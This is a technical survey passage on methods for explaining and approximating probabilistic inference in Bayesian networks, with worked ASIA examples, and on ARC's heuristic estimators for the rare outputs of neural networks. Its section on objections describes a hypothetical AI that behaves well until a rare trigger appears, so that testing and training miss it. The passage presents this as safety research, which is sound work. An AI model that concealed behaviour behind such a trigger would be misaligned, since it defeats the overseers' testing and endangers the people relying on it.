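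The score is the same in both directions, so it cannot distinguish causes from effects. Someone had to enter the causal directions by hand. Otherwise, the program might report that a car was more likely to be faulty because its driver was more likely to get a ticket.

### Replacing the network with a small tree

Chen and colleagues took a different approach, which was to look for a small part of the network that gives nearly the same answer by itself. Their program, GraphExp, explains the belief about a target X with a subgraph that contains X, has no loops and has at most C variables, where C is roughly the number of items a person can hold in mind. If b is the belief in the full network and b̃ the belief in the subgraph, the program tries to minimise

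KL(b‖b̃) + KL(b̃‖b)

The method builds each explanation as a small tree, starting with X alone and adding one neighbouring variable at a time. It uses beam search, so the user can choose from several explanations. It then runs belief propagation on each tree, where there are few messages and they don't travel in loops.

Finding the best subgraph is NP-hard, and adding variables one at a time is not guaranteed to come close. Chen and colleagues show why with a target that starts at 50% and has two neighbours. One neighbour alone would move it to 79.4%, the other alone to 10.8%, and both together to 31.8%. Adding either neighbour alone to an empty explanation therefore moves the result further from the correct 31.8%.

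In tests on ten networks, some with millions of variables and links, GraphExp was reported to be more faithful than the alternatives. But the measure of faithfulness compares only the final beliefs, so a small tree could match a belief while leaving out variables that matter, if their effects happened to cancel.

In the triangle of accounts, no tree can reproduce the result of belief propagation. Every subgraph without a loop gives account A a 60% probability of fraud, while belief propagation on the full triangle gives 76.7%. The correct probability is 60%, so the tree's explanation error of −16.7 points exactly cancels the approximation error of +16.7 points. An investigator who read only the tree would have a sound argument for 60% but would not know why the program reported 76.7%.

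### Following the direction of the evidence

*Qualitative belief propagation* imitates the people in Henrion and Druzdzel's study who reasoned about a man's sneezing one event at a time, rarely using numbers. It passes only a sign along each link, which is plus if the evidence makes the next event more likely and minus if less likely. It multiplies the signs along a chain.

Harry is sneezing and has noticed paw marks when he hears barking. The method explains the effect on the probability that he has a cold as follows:

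1. Barking is evidence of a dog (plus).
2. A dog would explain the paw marks, which weakens the evidence for a cat (minus).
3. A less likely cat makes an allergy less likely (plus).
4. A less likely allergy does less to explain the sneezing, so a cold becomes more likely (minus).

The two minus signs cancel, so barking makes a cold more likely. This trace is short, and a reader can challenge any line of it.

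Steps 2 and 4 depend on explaining away, and Henrion and Druzdzel worked out when it applies. Suppose that a and b are independent causes and someone observes their common effect c. Confirming one cause lowers the probability of the other exactly when

P(c | both) × P(c | neither) < P(c | a only) × P(c | b only)

For ASIA's X-ray, the left side is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 and the right side is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.960, so tuberculosis and lung cancer compete. If the inequality is reversed, each cause makes the other more likely. For example, a fire needs both fuel and a spark, so someone who sees smoke and then finds fuel has more reason to believe there was a spark.

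The signs show the direction of a change but not its size. In Henrion and Druzdzel's network, barking raises the probability of a cold from about 27% to 44%, but the trace shows only that it rises. The method as they described it also works only for yes/no variables in networks without loops, where a single path connects any two variables.

When evidence reaches a variable along two paths with opposite effects, knowing the direction of each effect isn't enough to determine the net effect. In the ASIA network, if a patient is short of breath, confirming bronchitis makes smoking more likely, and therefore lung cancer too. But bronchitis also explains the breathlessness, which makes lung cancer less likely. The exact calculation shows that the second effect is stronger, with the probability of lung cancer falling from 10.3% to 7.8%.

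### Weighing the evidence

Comparing paths requires a number for each. The *weight of evidence*, an idea that goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878 and that the statistician I. J. Good later popularised, measures how strongly evidence e supports a hypothesis h:

weight = ln [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

By Bayes' rule, e adds this same amount to the log-odds of h. An abnormal X-ray has a weight of ln(0.98/0.0597) = 2.80 for lung cancer.

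*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) recommends the measure partly because it keeps the evidence separate from the prior, which people often neglect when they interpret a posterior. The same weight of 2.80 that raises one patient's probability from 5.5% to 48.9% would raise another's from 20% to 80.4%. An explanation that lists the prior and the weight separately shows that the difference comes from the prior. Most of the ten machine-learning practitioners in the paper's study could use a tool based on these weights, although some struggled with the idea of a prior.

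When there are several findings, the weights still add up exactly, provided that each is calculated given the findings before it. The division of credit then depends on the order:

| Order | X-ray | No tuberculosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray first | 2.80 | 0.18 | 2.98 |
| Tuberculosis test first | 2.98 | 0 | 2.98 |

Neither row is wrong. But a doctor who saw only the second might conclude that the tuberculosis test had been a waste of time.

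Weight of evidence also measures what a finding contributes without showing how it reaches the target. INSITE's explanations include the path. BANTER, a tutoring program for Bayesian networks that Peter Haddawy and colleagues described in 1997, refined the approach. Sevilla considers both limited when chains interact, as they do here. The chain from the tuberculosis test to lung cancer has an effect only because the X-ray is abnormal.

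Later methods took more account of such interactions. Jeroen Keppens distinguished *convergent* arguments, which each support a conclusion independently, from *linked* arguments, which depend on one another. *Support graphs*, by Sjoerd Timmer and colleagues, connect all the evidence to the target in a series of steps. Sevilla objects that they don't separate the effects of the premises within a step.

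### Factor arguments

Sevilla's own method tries to do both. A *factor argument* is a part of the factor graph that leads from one or more observed variables, through the probability tables, to the target, without going in a circle. Each table along the way is a step that turns evidence about some variables into evidence about the next. The *step effect* on a variable is

Σ (table × effects on the premises) / Σ table

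where both sums run over all the other variables in the table. The numerator is much like a message in belief propagation. Dividing by the second sum is meant to remove what the table would imply without any evidence. If several steps lead to the same variable, their effects multiply.

The *strength* of an argument for an outcome is the natural logarithm of its effect on that outcome divided by its average effect on the others. For a yes/no target, this is simply the amount it adds to the log-odds. Here is the argument for lung cancer from an abnormal X-ray and the absence of tuberculosis:

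1. The X-ray table gives "either" an effect of 0.98 for yes and 0.05 for no. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.9515 and 0.0485.
2. Without tuberculosis, "either" is yes exactly when the patient has lung cancer. The table for "either" therefore passes on 0.9515 for cancer and 0.0485 for no cancer.
3. The strength is ln(0.9515/0.0485) = 2.98.

Adding 2.98 to the prior log-odds of −2.84 gives 0.13, or a probability of 53.3%, which is exact.

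If the patient also has bronchitis, a second argument runs through smoking, with a strength of 0.26. The total strength is then 0.39, which gives a probability of 59.6%, and this is also exact. A doctor can see both arguments, compare their strengths and add them up.

The calculation is less accurate when nobody has tested for tuberculosis. The formula then sums over tuberculosis in the table for "either", and it gives "yes" and "no" equal weight, as though half of all patients had the disease instead of 1.04%. This reduces the X-ray's strength from the correct 2.80 to 0.64. The estimated probability of lung cancer is 10.0%, when it should be 48.9%.

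So the formula can be badly wrong on one of the simplest questions ASIA can answer. Sevilla wrote that he settled on it after some experimentation. Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues present a fuller version of the method in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024), where they call the step effect "purely heuristic" and say it has no clear semantics. Reassuringly, an argument does have zero strength if its evidence has no bearing on the target.

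### When two arguments have to be one

Listing arguments separately encourages readers to add them up, so the program has to check that this gives the right result. Two arguments are *independent* if the product of their effects equals the effect of the combined argument.

Multiplying the separate effects of two findings can give the wrong answer when the findings interact, as in an AND gate. Let A and B be two fair coin flips, and let C be true only if both come up heads. The prior odds of C are 1 to 3. Learning only that A is heads multiplies the odds by 3, to 1 to 1, and learning only that B is heads does the same. Multiplying by 3 twice gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, but C is certain if both coins are heads. An explanation must therefore present the two findings as a single argument.

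Exact independence is rare, so Sevilla accepts approximate independence. For a yes/no target, the program compares the log-odds shift of the combined argument with the sum of the separate arguments' shifts, and keeps the arguments separate if the difference is below a threshold, such as 0.5. In ASIA, the X-ray alone has a strength of 0.64 and the absence of tuberculosis alone has zero, but together they have a strength of 2.98. The difference is 2.33, so the program keeps them together, which is how the method handles explaining away.

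By contrast, bronchitis affects shortness of breath both directly and through smoking and lung cancer. These two paths are not quite independent, but the difference is within 0.03, so presenting them as separate arguments loses almost nothing.

### Searching for the arguments

To find the arguments for a given patient, the program:

1. lists every path from an observed variable to the target that does not revisit a variable or pass through another observed variable;
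2. tries every combination of these paths that does not go in a circle;
3. keeps a combination only if no way of splitting it into smaller arguments gives approximately the same effect;
4. drops any argument that is part of a larger one it has kept;
5. sorts the rest by strength and shows the strongest.

The number of paths can grow factorially with the number of variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of paths. Twenty paths have over a million combinations, and the program may have to try many ways of splitting each combination.

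In practice, the program limits the length of the paths and the number it will combine. If it combines at most two, twenty paths have only 210 combinations, counting single paths. The program then checks the remaining arguments in pairs and merges any that depend on each other.

Checking only pairs can miss interactions among three or more findings. Suppose a target is true when an odd number of three fair coins come up heads. Any one or two of the coins provide no information about the target, so every pair passes the test. The program would report that none of the coins matters, even though the three together determine the target. Relationships like this are probably uncommon in medicine, but checking pairs does not guarantee independence.

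### From arguments to sentences

The program turns each argument into text with templates. It begins with "We have observed that" and the findings, then adds a sentence for each step. The verb is "causes" when a step runs from cause to effect and "is evidence that" when it runs the other way. An adverb indicates the size of the shift in log-odds:

| Shift in log-odds | Adverb |
|---|---|
| Above 10 | Certainly |
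| 1 to 10 | Strongly |
| 0.5 to 1 | Moderately |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Weakly |
| Below 0.1 | Tenuously |

For the X-ray and the negative tuberculosis test, the explanation is that the abnormal X-ray makes "tuberculosis or cancer" much more likely, and that this and the absence of tuberculosis make lung cancer much more likely. A *contrastive* version first gives the usual conclusion from "tuberculosis or cancer" and then describes how the absence of tuberculosis changes it. An *overview* gives only the findings and the conclusion, without the steps between them.

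These sentences are easy to follow, and participants in a small 2024 user study preferred them to an older method's. But they lose a lot of information. "Strongly" can mean multiplying the odds by anything from 3 to 22,000. The templates also leave out the prior, so a reader cannot tell what the final probability is. The overview for this patient is that "we infer" lung cancer, although its probability is only 53.3%. A doctor who saw the numerical strengths and the prior would know that the case was close to even.

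Wording can also hide mistakes in the input. In one of Sevilla's examples, the patient does not have bronchitis in the list of observations, but the generated explanation treats her as having it. In this case, a reader who compares the text with the list can easily spot the discrepancy.

### How closely the arguments match the inference

Adding the strengths of all the arguments to the prior log-odds gives an estimate of the posterior. In 2021, Sevilla compared this estimate with the output of belief propagation on 200 random questions for each of two networks. As a baseline, he measured the error from reporting only the prior.

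| Measure | ASIA, arguments | ASIA, evidence ignored | ALARM, arguments | ALARM, evidence ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error in probability | 7.8% | 17.2% | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| Median error in probability | 5.0% | 5.5% | 3.4% | 10.7% |
| Error exceeded in 5% of questions | 27.8% | 87.0% | 37.3% | 81.8% |
| Median error in log-odds | 0.77 | 0.86 | 1.63 | 1.62 |

The first three rows are in percentage points. The arguments cut the mean error by more than half on both networks. On ASIA, most of the improvement comes from avoiding very large errors, since the median barely changes.

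On ALARM, the arguments do no better in log-odds than ignoring the evidence. An error of 1.63 means that the odds are wrong by a factor of about five, enough to turn a 10% probability into 36% or 2%. Log-odds give more weight to errors near 0% and 100%, where a small difference in probability can be a large difference in odds. For a rare but serious disease, this may be the more relevant measure. Sevilla suggested that the search limits he had to impose on ALARM might explain the poor result.

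The 2024 tests covered seven networks with between 5 and 37 variables, again with 200 random questions each. The mean error ranged from 0.07 to 0.14, and the rank correlation with belief propagation was at least 0.92. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that the arguments are qualitatively right, but found that the estimates tend to be too extreme, which means the arguments are given too much weight on average. They left the cause for future work.

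A high rank correlation is compatible with this problem. If a method doubled every log-odds, it would rank the answers perfectly but report 84% when the correct answer was 70%. The arguments may therefore be reliable for identifying which questions have high probabilities but unreliable for estimating those probabilities.

Both tests also used belief propagation as the standard, so they measure explanation error but not the approximation error that belief propagation can make on networks with loops.

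Computing time rose sharply with the size and treewidth of the network, even when the program combined no more than two paths. Allowing larger combinations took much longer and made no significant difference to accuracy. Sevilla and colleagues recommend the current method for networks of around 20 variables with a treewidth of about two. At that treewidth, variable elimination on yes/no variables never needs a table with more than eight entries, so computing the exact answer is almost instant. Sevilla aims to handle more than 100 variables, where approximation is more likely to be necessary, but that would require a faster search.

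## Heuristic rules and heuristic estimators

Instead of searching slowly for arguments during a consultation, a doctor can use a table of results from a search done in advance. She then only has to look up her patient's findings and add the entries. Such a table includes only the few most important interactions between findings. Researchers have recently tried something similar on neural networks, to estimate how often a network will produce a particular output without running it on many inputs.

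### Scoring tables

Sevilla builds his table in four steps, which he sets out in *Trying to approximate Statistical Models as Scoring Tables*:

1. Find every path from another variable to the target that does not visit any variable twice.
2. Work out which observations allow evidence to pass along each path.
3. Send the evidence along the path once, using nearly the same calculation as for factor arguments, and record how much the target's log-odds change.
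4. Sort the entries by the size of the change.

The user picks out the entries that apply to a patient and adds their scores to the prior log-odds.

The second step is needed because of explaining away. In ASIA, a visit to Asia can affect the probability of lung cancer through tuberculosis and "either", but only if someone has observed "either", the X-ray or shortness of breath. The visit has two possible values, as does each of those three variables, so this path needs 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 entries. For a patient who is short of breath, has neither bronchitis nor tuberculosis, and has not been to Asia, the absence of tuberculosis adds 0.3 to the log-odds of lung cancer. The entry for the visit does not apply, because once tuberculosis is ruled out, whether she visited Asia no longer affects the probability of lung cancer.

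Sevilla compared the tables with exact answers over all possible sets of findings. The median error on ASIA was 0.15 in log-odds, enough to turn 50% into 54%. On CHILD, a larger network for diagnosing heart disease in newborns, the results were off by about 0.5, enough to turn 50% into 62%. These are informal figures from a blog post, and Sevilla suspected a systematic error on CHILD that he did not know how to fix. The ASIA figure may also make the method look more accurate than it is, because more than half of the possible inputs include a value for "either", which a doctor cannot observe directly and which largely determines the answer.

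The tables also fail on noisy-OR networks such as QMR-DT, in which each cause has an independent chance of producing an effect. For example, suppose diseases A, B and C each affect 1% of patients and each cause a fever 80% of the time, and 2% of patients have a fever for some other reason. A fever adds 3.12 to the log-odds of A. Confirming B subtracts 2.94, because B explains the fever, and confirming C instead has the same effect. If both B and C are confirmed, a table that adds scores subtracts 2.94 twice and gives −2.76, as though a fever were strong evidence against A. The exact figure is +0.03, because confirming C changes little once B has explained the fever.

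An extra entry for B and C together would fix this case. But a finding with 20 possible causes might need an entry for every combination of the other 19, which is about half a million.

### Scoring systems learned from data

Sevilla took some of his inspiration from Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, who fit a table of points directly to past cases. Their risk scores use small whole numbers, chosen to minimise

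average of ln(1 + exp(−y × score)) + C × (number of findings with points)

where y is 1 for patients with the disease and −1 for the rest. The average is small when patients with the disease get high scores and the others get low ones. The constant C sets how much a finding has to improve the fit to earn a place in the table. Restricting the points to whole numbers makes the problem much harder to solve, so the program uses integer programming, a search method that can also prove how far its best table is from the optimum.

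A doctor who adds up these points does exactly what the model does, so the explanation error is zero. Sevilla's table only approximates a network, so its user has to consider how much their outputs differ.

The two approaches also deal differently with findings that overlap. In ASIA, adding separate scores for smoking and bronchitis would give a smoker with bronchitis a 12.6% probability of lung cancer, when the correct answer is 10%. Sevilla's table drops the bronchitis entry when the doctor knows whether the patient smokes. A system fitted to records of just these two findings would give bronchitis no points, because it adds no information about lung cancer once smoking status is known. This works for patients whose smoking status is recorded, but when it is missing, the system can't use bronchitis as evidence even though it would be informative.

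### Tallying and take-the-best

Some rules use no weights. They suit questions where the doctor needs a choice rather than a probability, such as which of two patients is more likely to have lung cancer. *Tallying* counts the findings in favour of each option and picks the option with more. *Take-the-best*, which the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996, ranks the findings by how often each one points to the right option when the two options differ on it. It then goes down the list and picks the option favoured by the first finding on which they differ.

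Suppose one patient has an abnormal X-ray but does not smoke and has no bronchitis, while another has a normal X-ray but smokes and has bronchitis. Tallying picks the smoker by two findings to one. Take-the-best uses only the X-ray and picks the non-smoker. The exact probabilities in ASIA are 14.2% for the non-smoker and 0.2% for the smoker, so take-the-best is right.

Take-the-best does well here because the X-ray outweighs the lower-ranked findings combined. Changing the X-ray result from normal to abnormal moves the log-odds by 6.6, smoking moves them by 2.4, and bronchitis adds nothing once smoking is known. When findings contribute independently and each one outweighs all the later ones combined, take-the-best always makes the same choice as the full calculation. It fails when several weaker findings together should overrule the strongest.

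Tallying does better when the cues matter about equally and there is little data for estimating their weights. For example, suppose five independent cues, each normally distributed with a variance of 1, have true weights of 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and the outcome also includes random noise with a variance of 4. Ordinary regression estimates five weights, while a tallying-style model estimates one weight and uses it for every cue. The table gives the calculated average squared error on new cases, excluding the noise.

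| Past cases | Five estimated weights | One shared weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.43 | 0.33 |
| 165 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

With 20 cases, errors in the estimated weights reduce accuracy more than treating the weights as equal does. With 1,000 cases, the regression estimates the differences between the weights well, and the simpler model is less accurate because it ignores them. If one cue had a weight of 3 and the others 0.5, the shared-weight model would do worse even with 20 cases, with an error of 5.5 compared with 1.43 for the regression.

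Results like the one in the first row have led some psychologists to argue that ignoring information is an advantage in itself. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love offered a different explanation. They proved that tallying and take-the-best are limiting cases of Bayesian inference with infinitely strong priors.

For tallying, the prior restricts each weight to be positive and follows half of a bell curve with spread s. The average weight under this prior is about 0.8s. As s shrinks, the prior becomes stronger, and the amount by which the data can move a weight shrinks with s². When s is very small, the weights therefore differ negligibly relative to their size, so adding up the weighted cues amounts to counting them. For take-the-best, the prior suppresses information about how the cues are correlated. In the limit, each cue has the weight it would have on its own, and these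 weights give the order in which to consult the cues.

Ordinary regression is at the other end of the scale, with a very weak prior. In all of Parpart, Jones and Love's simulations, a prior of intermediate strength did better than either end. So the simple rules work when their built-in assumptions are roughly true, and reducing the influence of unreliable information is better than throwing it away. But an intermediate model is harder to use without a computer, because it has unequal, fitted weights that a person can't apply by counting.

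### Bayesian interpolants

A short rule can also explain a decision that a much larger model has already made. McMillan (2020), in *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences*, borrowed the idea from logic. If A implies B, an *interpolant* is a statement I that follows from A, implies B, and uses only terms that A and B share. McMillan's version replaces implication with high probability:

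P(I | A) ≥ α and P(B | I) ≥ α

For a neural network that recognises handwritten digits, A is an image, B is the prediction "7", and I is a condition on a few units in one of the network's inner layers, such as "unit 42 is below 0.2 and unit 76 is above 3.5". The program builds I one threshold at a time. It searches the units for the threshold that best predicts the network's output, considering only thresholds that hold for the image and for a large enough share of the other images the network classifies as 7. It then discards the images that fail this condition and repeats the search until the combined condition is precise enough or too long.

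In McMillan's test, the chosen layer had 4,732 units. For ten images of a 7, the conditions averaged 3.2 parts, and the network output "7" for 98.2% of the images that met them. They held for only 12.3% of the images it classified as 7, so the explanation of one 7 doesn't apply to most others. Requiring the conditions to cover more images made them longer but slightly more precise on new images, because a condition that fits only a few training images may fit them by chance.

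The two inequalities do not guarantee that A makes B likely. In ASIA, confirmed tuberculosis makes "either" certain, and 84.8% of patients for whom "either" is yes have lung cancer. With α = 0.8, "either" is therefore a valid interpolant between tuberculosis and lung cancer, even though a patient with confirmed tuberculosis has only a 5.5% probability of lung cancer. Inferring B from A through I assumes that A does not change the probability of B once I is known. McMillan avoids the false conclusion by explaining only predictions the network has made, but the condition he finds could still be a poor explanation of why it made them.

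### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) treats independence as a default assumption that later information can overturn. Its rule is to estimate the average of a product of two quantities as the product of their averages, unless there is a known reason why the quantities are related. Christiano, Neyman and Xu work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies AI safety.

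In the ASIA network, lung cancer affects 5.5% of patients and bronchitis 45%, so the default estimate of the share with both is 0.055 × 0.45 = 2.5%. But smoking causes both diseases. Among smokers, 10% × 60% = 6% have both, and among non-smokers, 1% × 30% = 0.3%. Half of the patients smoke, so the revised estimate is 3.15%. This is exact because smoking is the only link between the two diseases in the network until someone observes shortness of breath. In a less well-understood system, someone might later find another link and revise the estimate again.

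Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the default probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is 1/(ln N)². But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Combining this with all other known corrections raises the estimate by about 30%. Nobody has proved the resulting formula, or even that there are infinitely many twin primes.

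Christiano and colleagues distinguish two reasons why such an estimate may be wrong, and the probabilities account only for the first. The first is chance. For example, the uncorrected rule predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four. The second is a connection that nobody has noticed. The same rule predicts, with a probability of 100%, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1, until someone notices that one number in each pair must be even.

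### Heuristic estimators

A *heuristic estimator* would turn this style of reasoning into an algorithm. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and always returns a best guess, whereas a program that checks proofs accepts a proof, accepts a disproof, or leaves the question undecided.

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a heuristic estimator should have. It should get constants right, and its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates. It should accept proofs. Irrelevant arguments should not change its answer, nor should repeating or reordering the relevant ones. It should presume that two quantities are independent when no argument connects them. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

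Their best attempt keeps track of chosen correlations and treats the rest as zero, but it often produces impossible probabilities. For instance, exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and each has a one-third chance. Any two of these outcomes have a covariance of −1/9, since they cannot both happen. If we use the averages and the covariances but ignore any three-way interaction, the estimated probability that all three candidates win is

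1/27 + 3 × (1/3) × (−1/9) = −2/27

or about −7%. Everything we put into the calculation was true.

A valid argument could make even a perfect estimator less accurate. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1. With no other information, the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A = +1 raises the guess to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the original guess was closer. Someone who chooses which true arguments to present can therefore mislead the estimator, and presumably also a person reading the same arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

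### Rare outputs of language models

Sampling is the obvious alternative, but it works poorly when an event is rare. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a small language model would choose a particular next token (a word or word fragment) when given random text. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of text, such as random English words and Python code. They ran each model on 2³² (about four billion) inputs to find the true frequencies, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always return zero.

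Two of their methods were forms of *importance sampling*, which oversamples inputs that are more likely to produce the target token and gives them smaller weights to compensate. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other changes one token at a time in a Markov chain, which lets it find combinations of tokens that together make the target more likely.

The other two methods fit a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolate to the rare event. One of them, *quadratic logit decomposition*, uses the presumption of independence. It splits the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so the first part from one input can be combined with the second part from any other. The 65,536 inputs then yield about four billion combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target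 token. The other method is simpler and fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Many estimates were zero, for which the penalty is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first fitted a correction curve to each method's results. They used the best single constant as a baseline in place of plain sampling.

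The two importance sampling methods performed best. Quadratic logit decomposition came next, and the bell curve was barely better than the constant. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one that adjusts tokens separately worked better on the smaller models and the one that uses a Markov chain worked better on the larger ones, perhaps because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

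The method based on the presumption of independence beat the baseline but lost to importance sampling. Wu and Hilton argued that it was still worth developing, because importance sampling has to find actual inputs that trigger the output, which can be very hard. For example, finding an input that produces a given cryptographic hash is practically impossible, but treating the hash function's output as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability. Their tests did not include a case like this, and covered only single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens were chosen independently.

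*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets and returns zero. The decomposition makes its two parts uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, and in practice the method mostly overestimates the probabilities of rare events. The paper proposes breaking a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplying their conditional probabilities.

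### Competing with sampling

In 2025 ARC made matching sampling its main goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes that every neural network has an explanation, roughly no longer than its list of parameters, that lets an estimator do as well as sampling in the same amount of time. If sampling uses 1/ε² inputs, the estimator's average squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the output. ARC calls this the *matching sampling principle*. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer, the estimator has to answer a range of randomly chosen questions about the network.

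The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it has to deduce the answer from the network's structure. Suppose the default estimate for a network's average output is 0, and a program runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1, but a mechanistic one would estimate 100/2ⁿ, keeping the default of 0 for the untested inputs because it has no structural evidence that they also give 1.

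ARC does not expect people to read these explanations. They might be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself, and written in a formal language for an algorithm to use. An estimator could therefore succeed completely and still fail the standards of simulability and scrutability, because a person could not check its explanations.

The clearest result so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents *cumulant propagation*, a method that estimates a network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running any inputs through it. The method summarises each layer's activity with numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a normal distribution.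 The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, up to a chosen order K.

A network with two units shows what each order contributes. One unit outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. If x follows a standard bell curve, the sum of the two outputs averages 0.80. Treating the units as independent gives the sum a variance of 0.68. But the units are never active together, so including their covariance lowers the variance to the correct 0.36.

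The true probability that the sum exceeds 3 is 0.27%. A normal distribution with the wrong variance gives 0.38%, while one with the correct variance gives 0.013%, about 20 times too low. The sum is skewed, which only higher-order cumulants can capture. Correcting the correlation made the estimate of this rare event much worse, the kind of setback Christiano and colleagues warned about.

Wu and colleagues tested values of K from 1 to 4 on networks with 256 units per layer. For the same number of arithmetic operations, their best versions reduced the squared error by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the method did worse than sampling at K = 4. They also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a somewhat simpler type of unit, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width when the required accuracy is high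 enough.

The method did especially well on rare events. In a test with four hidden layers, it used about as much computation as drawing 5,700 samples. Its error was under 30% for probabilities near 1 in 570,000, which sampling with that much computation would nearly always estimate as zero. It outperformed every alternative tested until the probabilities were almost 100 times smaller.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In the current code, minor calculations that add little to this count take up most of the running time. More importantly, the guarantees apply only to networks with random weights, not to trained ones. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. In 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve on the method, starting with eight hidden layers, and acknowledged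 that its own algorithms break down as networks get deeper. Contestants may use sampling, though ARC expects the best algorithms to avoid it.

### Objections to estimating rare failures

ARC hopes to eventually estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, and to train the system until the estimate is very low. ARC also directs readers to a series of objections by David Matolcsi, who used to work there.

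In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi argues that some of the necessary correlations are not in the network. In his example, an AI system behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts and the properties are independent, all three occur together about once in 125 billion prompts. If the same prompts tend to have all three, the true figure could be as high as 2 in 10,000. The true figure depends on what people write, so it cannot be found by analyzing the network.

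ARC replies that an estimator needs to know only as much about such correlations as the network does. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but doubts that a network "knows" how often users will trigger its odd behaviour. He says that after a year at ARC he still could not explain what "knowing" means here. The random-network experiments don't test this objection, because their inputs are independent by design.

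He also describes Wu and Hilton's experiment as a negative result for ARC's approach, which is fair given which methods won. The later work on random networks is better evidence that analysing structure can beat sampling on rare events, though it used untrained networks and compared against plain sampling and a few other baselines.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, another post in the series, Matolcsi asks where to draw the line between facts about a network that need an explanation and facts that happen to be true. A researcher who had since returned to ARC replied that by 2026 ARC had much clearer answers to most of his questions, and that these answers were easier to prove wrong, though not necessarily more comforting.

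A system that deliberately waits for a rare signal is perhaps the hardest case. Matolcsi repeats Christiano's example of an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number that nobody can yet factorise. Any test distribution that people can write today gives those factors a negligible probability. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of catastrophe would therefore be close to zero, and training against it would hardly change the system. ARC accepts this and expects to need a more sophisticated version of the method, but Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one.

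## Neural networks trained to do inference

Besides being the subject of inference, as with ARC's estimators, a neural network can perform inference itself. In *amortised inference*, researchers train a network on cases simulated from a probabilistic model until it can compute an approximate posterior directly from evidence. Training is slow but happens only once, so the time it takes is spread over all later queries. The sampler that Henrion described took 94 minutes per case on QMR-BN, the internal medicine network. A neural network that needed 100 hours of training and then answered instantly would have taken less total time than the sampler for 64 or more cases.

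### Training on simulated patients

For lung cancer in ASIA, the procedure goes like this:

1. Simulate a patient by working down the arrows, as in rejection sampling.
2. Hide whether she has lung cancer, along with some of the other variables, and give the rest to the neural network as evidence.
3. The network outputs a probability q of lung cancer. The penalty is −ln q if she has cancer and −ln(1 − q) if she does not. Adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce it.
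4. Repeat for millions of simulated patients, then freeze the weights.
5. For a real patient, enter the findings and read off q.

Nobody has to calculate a posterior at any point. Among simulated patients for whom the only evidence is an abnormal X-ray, 48.9% have lung cancer, so their average penalty is −0.489 ln q − 0.511 ln(1 − q). This is smallest when q is 48.9%, the exact posterior. More generally, for evidence x and target z:

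average of −ln q(z | x) = average KL divergence of q from P(z | x) + a constant

The constant is the average uncertainty of the exact posterior, which training cannot change, so reducing the penalty brings q closer to the posterior. *ZEUS* (2025), a paper on clustering tabular data, explains this for one family of such networks.

Variational inference usually minimises the reverse KL divergence, which weights each case by its probability under q, because it has no draws from the posterior. Here the simulated patients provide those draws, so training can weight cases by their true probability.

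### The amortisation gap

A network with limited capacity may have to be less accurate for some patients to be more accurate for others. The *amortisation gap* is the extra error from using one network for all evidence instead of fitting the best approximation to each case separately.

Suppose the network can only add a fixed number of points for each finding, and we train it on unlimited ASIA patients whose X-ray and tuberculosis results are both known. The best it can do is this:

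| X-ray | Tuberculosis | Share of simulated patients | Exact probability of cancer | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 88.95% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Abnormal | No | 10.01% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Abnormal | Yes | 1.02% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| Normal | Yes | 0.02% | 5.5% | 0.006% |

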